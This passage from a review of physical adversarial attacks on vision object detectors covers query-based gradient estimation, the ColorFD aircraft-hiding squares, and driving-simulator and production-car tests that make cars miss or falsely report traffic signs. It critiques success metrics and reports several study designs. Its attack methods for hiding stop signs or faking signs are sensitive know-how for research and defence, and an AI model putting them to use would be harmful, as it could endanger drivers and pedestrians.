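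Dissimilar surrogates often disagree about how to change the same spot on the car. Liu and colleagues divide the texture into blocks of 16 by 16 texels and adjust the gradients separately in each block. If the columns of a matrix G are the detectors' gradients for one block, the adjusted gradients are

G′ = √λ̄ · G (GᵀG)^(−1/2)

where λ̄ is the average squared length of the original gradients. The new gradients all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The program then adds them up, giving more weight to detectors that are still hard to fool.

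Suppose two detectors have the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 1). Their plain average, (2, 0.5), mostly follows the first detector's gradient. The adjusted gradients are about (2.9, 0) and (0, 2.9), and their average, about (1.5, 1.5), follows both equally. Now suppose the gradients are equally long but conflict, such as (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The plain average is (0.2, 0.4), and the adjusted average, about (0.32, 0.63), is longer but points in the same direction. With equal weights, then, the method balances strong and weak gradients but doesn't resolve a conflict between two equally strong ones. Liu and colleagues also say that the method shortens the step where gradients conflict, but by their formula the length of the sum doesn't depend on the angles between the gradients.

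The adjustment helps, especially when applied in small blocks. An attack counts as successful if the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. Applying the adjustment to the whole texture at once gave a success rate of 62.9% on the surrogates, while applying it in blocks of 16 by 16 gave 76.8%.

| Detectors | Simulation | Simulation, no feature loss | 1:18 model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 57.9% | 65.7% |
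| Other convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Other transformers | 80.0% | 64.9% | 70.6% |

The camouflage worked better on unseen detectors than on the surrogates. The surrogates may be harder to fool, so this doesn't mean that transfer strengthens an attack. In another test, a camouflage designed on Swin-T and YOLOv3 lowered Swin-T's average precision from 93.8 to 41.5 and that of Cascade R-CNN, which wasn't used in the design, from 89.8 to 21.8.

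The feature loss in the table flattens the detectors' internal response to the car, as well as lowering their output scores. Liu and colleagues credit it with improving transfer, because success on unseen detectors fell by 13 to 15 percentage points without it. But success on the surrogates fell by 19 points, so the loss seems to strengthen the attack in general.

### Estimating gradients from answers

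An attacker who can query the target doesn't need it to resemble a surrogate. The simplest way to estimate a gradient is by finite differences, changing one value at a time and measuring how the score responds:

gᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x) ] / h

Here f is the score the attacker wants to lower, h is a small change and eᵢ selects one colour value. If raising that value by 0.01 lowers the score from 0.800 to 0.799, the estimated slope is −0.1. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, estimating one gradient takes 921,601 queries, and an attack of ten steps takes over nine million.

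An attacker can use fewer queries by estimating the gradient from random directions. The attacker adds and subtracts a faint random pattern, measures the difference in score, multiplies the pattern by that difference, and averages the results over many patterns. With m patterns and n adjustable values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(m/n). For the full image, a thousand patterns take 2,000 queries and give a similarity of only about 0.03. If the design has 20 adjustable numbers, 21 queries are enough to measure every slope. Query attacks on detectors therefore tend to use small or simple patterns. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) estimate gradients from random directions for a compact patch, search for a good position at the same time, and enlarge the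 patch only when progress stalls. Their attack worked better on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN than on the transformer YOLOS.

Other attacks try random changes and keep those that lower the score, without estimating a gradient. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) notes that one such method, Square Attack, often fools image classifiers within a few dozen queries. Query attacks don't always need scores. An attack by Navaratnarajah and colleagues used only the position and label of each box, and it matched or outperformed other black-box attacks on detectors.

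An attacker can use queries to achieve most of the white-box effect on stored images. In the table by Yahn and colleagues, the black-box attack GARSDC left DETR-R50 at 6.0 mAP, close to AFOG's 4.1, though it used a perturbation budget of 0.05 and more than 3,000 iterations. Nguyen and colleagues call attacks with 5,000 to 100,000 queries impractical because a defender could easily notice them. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes that defenders also make a classifier's answers less informative by randomly rescaling its raw scores.

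### ColorFD: coloured squares on aircraft

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines queries with a physical test. The attack hides aircraft in overhead images by placing four squares, each a solid colour, on every aircraft. If each square has two numbers for position and three for colour, the design has 20 numbers per aircraft.

ColorFD uses finite differences only to decide where to search. It slides a coloured window across the aircraft, tries several colours at each position and records how much the detector's confidence changes. It leaves the colour on the most sensitive region and repeats the search for the next one. Differential evolution then optimises the coloured squares. It maintains a population of candidate designs and creates new ones by moving an existing design towards the best so far and adding the difference between two others. A new design replaces an old one if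 it lowers the summed confidence for all the aircraft in the image. If the new design is worse overall but better for one aircraft, ColorFD copies that aircraft's squares into the old design and tests the result.

Guo and colleagues show the number of queries only in a chart, but their settings allow a rough estimate. They use 100 rounds and a population multiplier of 3. In a common implementation of differential evolution, the population size is the multiplier times the number of variables, which would give 60 designs for one aircraft and 240 for four. The search would take about 6,000 queries for an image with one aircraft and 24,000 for an image with four, not counting the search for sensitive regions. Some images also needed several attempts.

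To save queries, the team mapped the regions that are usually sensitive on twin-engine jets, so that ColorFD doesn't have to search for them on each aircraft. They made the map from 306 aircraft and apparently tested it on the same ones, since the reported percentages fit a test set of exactly 306. The saving also excludes the queries used to make the map.

The main digital test used 407 aircraft in 100 images. The table gives the share of aircraft that each detector missed.

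| Attack | Access | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | None | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Bbox-Att | Queries | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| AP-PA | White-box | 69.5% | 59.0% | 89.4% |
| BADEI | White-box | 77.2% | 77.6% | 94.8% |
| ColorFD, whole aircraft | Queries | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD, sensitive regions | Queries | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

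ColorFD's best version narrowly beat both white-box attacks on every detector. On YOLOv5u it hid eight more aircraft than BADEI, and its results vary from run to run. The attacks also use patterns of different kinds and sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of gradients. To isolate it, someone would have to optimise the same four squares with the target's gradients. Restricting ColorFD's search to sensitive regions weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the detector's hidden proposal stage.

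For the physical test, the team cut squares from paper in 75 predefined colours, stuck them onto four alloy model aircraft and photographed the models from a fixed position. YOLOv5u missed all four, even though the colours and positions were slightly off. With only four trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 47% at the 95% confidence level. The test also used only one detector and one camera view, compared with three detectors and a hundred scenes in the digital test, and included no random squares for comparison. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a different viewpoint, scale or camera position could move the squares off the sensitive regions.

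If the scene is still and the camera is fixed, an attacker can optimise a pattern for one view and then build it, which avoids most of the timing problem. In this respect, ColorFD is closer to a physical per-image attack than most printed patterns. But its squares are conspicuous, and it has not been shown to work when the camera moves.

### Is access the main obstacle?

Getting the target's gradients is a secondary obstacle to a physical per-image attack. Lu, Sibai and Fabry had the gradients of their detector, and Kurakin and colleagues had those of their classifier, yet resizing or photographing the images still undid many of their faint perturbations. An attacker with a complete copy of a car's detector would face the same problems with timing, alignment and fine detail.

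Access to the target's gradients matters more to someone who wants to fool a particular closed product with a visible pattern, but even then surrogate models can make up for much of the missing access. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the attack lost similar amounts when it moved from simulation to the model car: 9 percentage points on unseen detectors and 11 on the surrogates, whose gradients the designers had used.

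Queries are harder to make in the physical world. To test ColorFD's 6,000 or so trial designs in paper, someone would have to rearrange the squares about 6,000 times. A projector like the one Biton and colleagues used could change the pattern automatically, but only while the object and camera stay still. Many products also don't reveal a score. A car may show only whether it has recognised a sign, and its software may combine many frames before it reacts.

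## Tests of whole systems: driving simulators, production cars and installed cameras

In a car, other software combines the detector's output over time and decides how to respond, so the car can still brake for a stop sign that the detector misses in many frames. Tests of whole systems therefore measure system-level success, meaning that the whole product does the wrong thing, such as a car failing to stop. Attacks that hide a real sign have seldom achieved this, though making a car report a false sign seems to be easier.

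### From a detection to the brakes

A tracker links detections of the same object across successive frames. A common type uses a Kalman filter, which uses the object's motion to predict its position in the next frame and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. If the detector misses the object in a frame, the tracker continues with the prediction. It starts following an object after a set number of detections in a row and drops it after a set number of misses in a row. In Apollo, the self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, these numbers are 4 and 6, respectively.

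Suppose the tracker is already following a stop sign, and an attack makes the detector miss the sign in 60% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The chance that it misses all of the next six frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At a miss rate of 95%, the chance is about 74%. Misses do more damage before tracking starts, because the tracker needs four detections in a row to begin. At a miss rate of 60%, the chance of that in any given four frames is under 3%, though the detector processes many sets of four frames as the car approaches.

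The planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and a speed, such as a stop at the line, and the controller turns the plan into steering and braking. The car's movement changes the camera's next images. A car travelling at v metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs v²/12 metres to stop, or about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. To make the car run a stop sign, an attack has to keep the tracker from following the sign when the car reaches that distance. If the detector finds the sign later, the car can't stop in time.

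### Published attacks in a driving simulator

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks could make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They chose RP2, which Eykholt and colleagues used to make their 2018 posters and stickers; SIB, from Zhao and colleagues (2019); and FTE, from Jia and colleagues (2022). The attackers had full access to the detectors.

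The team printed full-size altered signs, put them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from distances of 45 down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per range. Then they drove a simulated car towards a simulated stop sign and randomly discarded detections at the rate the detector had missed the printed sign at that distance. The simulated car used a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

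The team tested each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, and the car never ran the stop sign. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine distance ranges. The figures for the ordinary sign were calculated from the detection rates the team measured at each distance.

| Attack | Detector | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed | Stop-sign violations |
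|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

Wang, Luo and colleagues report the miss rates for the altered signs as attack success rates, which makes the attacks look stronger than they were. YOLOv2 never found the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres and almost never found the altered one, so nearly every frame filmed beyond that distance counts as a success. RP2 raised the overall miss rate by only about 5 percentage points compared with the ordinary sign.

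The attacks also worked worst at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. YOLOv3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was following it in time for the car to brake.

The simulation discards detections at random, whereas misses in real video tend to come in clusters. Long runs of misses and long runs of detections are therefore both more likely in real video than in the simulation, so it isn't clear whether this simplification favours the car or the attacker.

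The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. In further tests with FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the team varied the tracker's settings and the braking. The unmodified attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all when the car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 detected an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres away. The team don't report how often the car ran an ordinary sign under these settings, so the attack may not have caused all the violations.

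### An attack designed around the vehicle

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle. Earlier designers had used expectation over transformation to make their patterns work at many distances, but had sampled all apparent sizes of the sign equally often. When a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. Its apparent size s is inversely proportional to the distance, so the number of frames near a given size is proportional to 1/s². The sign takes about four times as many frames to grow from 30 to 31 pixels as from 60 to 61.

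The team sampled sizes in this proportion. They limited the optimisation to the distances that affect whether the car stops, from the farthest point where the detector can find an ordinary sign to the last point where the car can still brake. They then printed and filmed the new signs and repeated the simulation.

| Attack | Detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
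| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Sampling the sizes realistically raised them by only 20 points on its own, and limiting the distances alone raised them by 28, so the redesign needed both changes. The 10% figure also required a penalty for roughness.

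The team say they left out speeds at which the car also ran an ordinary sign, which is presumably why YOLOv2 appears only at 25 mph and YOLOv3 only up to 30. But their earlier results show no violations with ordinary signs at any of the three speeds, and the team don't explain the difference.

The redesign is the best evidence against the claim that attacks on detectors can't affect a whole vehicle. It also shows that an average over frames is a poor guide to the outcome. For FTE on YOLOv5, the redesign raised the average miss rate from 41.0% to 62.3%, but it raised the share of 35 mph runs with violations from 0% to 100%.

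Even an unmodified attack could have serious effects when the object was a person. In simulations with an adversarial T-shirt from earlier work, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and the redesign raised this to 82%. The team measured the miss rates on video with the patterns pasted in by software, and reports no collision rate for ordinary clothing.

All these collisions and violations took place in a simulator. The team list this and the attacker's full access to the detector as limitations, and call for tests on commercial systems.

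### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each car uses a camera behind the windscreen to recognise traffic signs and displays them to the driver. The team designed the attack patterns on surrogate models and relied on them transferring to the cars. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only published sign-hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests.

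None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better than its original. The team designed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two surrogates gave 30 combinations, and the team did three drives for each.

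The team ran these tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph and starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. The team didn't test whether a car would brake.

| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Successful | Remembers signs |
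|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The successful ones were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, both against the stop sign on Car 2. Each attack failed on that car when designed on a different surrogate. The FTE paper had reported success on an unidentified commercial car, but FTE failed on all four cars in this test. The cars displayed ordinary signs in every run. The signs were put up only temporarily, so when a car displayed a sign despite an attack, it could not have taken that sign from a map.

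Wang, Xie and colleagues compare the 6.67% with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The comparison exaggerates the difference between academic models and commercial systems, because the original papers mostly counted frames, while Wang, Xie and colleagues count whole approaches to a sign. An attack that hides a sign in half the frames scores 50% in a frame-by-frame count, but it nearly always fails if the car needs to detect the sign only once during the approach.

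Three runs are also too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. The team argue that a few more runs would probably not change the results, since the car has many opportunities to detect the sign in each run and the outcomes never varied. More runs would have been difficult because three with every sign took over two hours per car, and thirty would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

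The team estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is generous because it treats one model as representative of its whole brand and includes the sales of five brands, although the team tested cars from only four. To protect the manufacturers, they list five possible models without identifying the four they tested, and they say the companies had agreed to this anonymity with them. They also told the makers of all four cars about the results, including the maker of Car 2, whose stop-sign recognition had failed.

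### Cars that remember signs

While investigating why there were so many failures, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and the stop sign on Car 2's display disappeared only after the car had passed it. Car 1 never kept the sign in memory.

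An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory for at least a minute, until they had passed its position. This makes sense for a driver, because a speed limit applies from the sign onwards, even if a lorry has blocked the camera's view.

Because the car stores signs it detects, a pattern meant to hide a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store that sign, whereas a pattern meant to create a false sign has to work only once.

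The team call memory one potential major factor in the low success rate, but the four cars provide little evidence for this. The only car the attacks fooled has a memory, and the one car without a memory was never fooled. With so few cars, differences between their detectors could easily hide the effect of memory. The team list several open questions, including why Car 2 recognised altered stop signs so poorly when it recognised every altered speed limit sign.

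### Measuring success over a whole approach

To include memory in tests on ordinary detectors, Wang, Xie and colleagues proposed two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a sign appear:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / (n·v·t))

Here d is the distance over which the detector normally finds the sign, divided into n segments, and fᵢ is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign. It could therefore store the sign at d/(v·t) moments during the whole approach, and the exponent is the number of these moments in each segment. The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all segments are multiplied.

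If an attack always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, its average success rate over frames is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern scores 0%, because the car detects and stores the sign in the near half, while an attack that makes a false sign appear scores 100%, because the car stores the false sign in the far half.

Now suppose there are ten independent moments. A car travelling 30 metres at 30 mph would have about ten if it could store a sign in about 0.22 seconds. A hiding attack has to work at all ten, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so even a 10% success rate at each moment gives it about a 65% chance overall (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To hide a sign in 90% of approaches, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99% at each moment.

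Real moments are not independent. A pattern may work or fail throughout an approach, depending on whether it suits the particular car and light. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. The tests on production cars give some reason to doubt independence. A hiding attack with a 35% chance of success per approach would normally succeed on some approaches and fail on others, but none of the 30 combinations did. Success rates close to 0% or 100% at each moment would also explain this.

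The measures imply that the low speed in the car tests made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and 3.7 seconds at 30 mph, so it has six times as many chances to store the sign at the lower speed. If a hiding attack has an independent 90% chance of blocking each one, and the car has ten chances at 30 mph and sixty at 5 mph, the attack succeeds 35% of the time at 30 mph but only 0.2% of the time at 5 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore have worked at normal speed.

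The team applied the measures to stop signs they printed and filmed outdoors. They didn't know exactly how long a car needs to store a sign, only that one second is enough, so they averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The white-box figures in the table are for the detector each attack was designed on, and the transfer figures are averages over six other models.

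| Hiding attack | White-box, average of frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average SysHA for transfer is 12.6%, which is a better comparison for the 6.67% on production cars than the original 51.6%. By this comparison, the commercial systems were harder to fool than academic models by a factor of about two, rather than eight.

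RP2 and FTE have surprisingly higher SysHA scores in transfer than on the detectors they were designed for. A single weak distance range can reduce SysHA almost to zero, and RP2 hid the sign from its own detector in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The transfer scores are averages over six models, so one or two models that an attack fools at every distance can raise them considerably.

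### When the car has to brake

SysHA suits a display, where a late detection still produces the right symbol, but it is less suitable for a car that has to brake by itself. The team calculated it over distances from 0 to 30 metres, so a detection at 7 metres counts against the attack, even though a car travelling at 30 mph that first detects the sign at that distance will run it.

The difference matters most for SIB. In the white-box test, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 56.6% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which is a large part of why its SysHA was only 45.1%. But between 15 and 30 metres, where a car travelling at 30 mph would have to detect the sign to stop in time, SIB hid it in at least 99.2% of frames.

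This also qualifies the 2023 finding that published attacks caused no violations. There, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in only 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Wang, Luo and colleagues had used images from SIB's creators, whereas the later team rebuilt the attack themselves. If the earlier simulation had used the later detection rates, the car would probably have run the sign at 30 mph. The 2023 finding therefore depends partly on which version of an attack the researchers printed.

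### False signs

Memory also reverses the ranking of attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared two attacks from the paper that introduced SIB, one that hides a stop sign and one that makes a false stop sign appear. In the white-box test, the hiding attack was about three times as successful when counted by frames. By the new measures, it scored 45.1% and the false-sign attack scored 87.6%. The gap was wider when the attacks were transferred to other models, at 12.4% and 64.2%.

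If two attacks have the same success rate at each moment, making a sign appear is never harder than hiding one, because hiding has to work at every moment and a false sign has to work only once. With five independent moments and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the false sign about 97%.

Refinements to false signs may therefore make little practical difference. One design places a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. Adding this design to RP2 raised the share of frames with a false sign by 22 percentage points, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

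A test on production cars agrees with this prediction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that makes cars report a sign that isn't there. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the attack patterns, which were either straight ahead or to the side. They made ten runs in each scenario and cleared the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car falsely displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

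Memory may not be the only reason for the large difference from 6.67%, because the two studies used different cars, signs and patterns. A plain copy of a real sign would presumably also appear on the display, so the practical importance of DiffSign depends on whether people would notice its patterns or recognise them as signs. As in the earlier study, success meant a wrong symbol on a screen, which a driver can ignore.

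Manufacturers face a trade-off between resisting false signs and resisting hiding attacks. If a car required a sign to stay in view for twice as long before storing it, the ten moments in the example would become five. With the same success rates at each moment, the false sign would succeed 41% of the time instead of 65%, but the hiding attack would succeed 59% of the time instead of 35%. In practice those per-moment rates would change too, because each longer moment would require a steadier detection.

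By the same reasoning, Wang, Xie and colleagues note, a defence against hiding a sign has to work at only one of the moments when the car can store it, while a defence against false signs has to work at all of them.

The effect of memory is less clear when an attack changes one sign into another, such as one speed limit into another. If the car keeps the first sign it stores, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away, but if later detections replace earlier ones, it has to work just before the car passes the sign. The team didn't test which rule the cars follow.

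### A patterned car in front of an installed camera

Evidence from installed surveillance cameras is much weaker. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen presented a test in which a Toyota covered in a computer-generated pattern drove past a Flock camera, which reads number plates and identifies vehicles. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes his claim that the test proved the pattern effective. The camera still recorded the car, but its software supposedly didn't recognise it as a vehicle. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from digital tests. Swearingen ran 31.7 million of them and was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Assodigitale's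 *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that these tests simulated printing and filming and used full access to the models' weights. The camera's alert logs remained unpublished. The best reported result on a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 cases. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) later described a video by Donut Media, the channel that had worked with Swearingen on the car. In it, the camera still detected the car with its first patterned covering, and missed it only after further changes that made the car impractical to drive. Swearingen's project took part in both tests and sells clothing with its patterns, so neither test was independent. Carscoops mentions no comparison with a plain covering, so the pattern's own effect is unknown.
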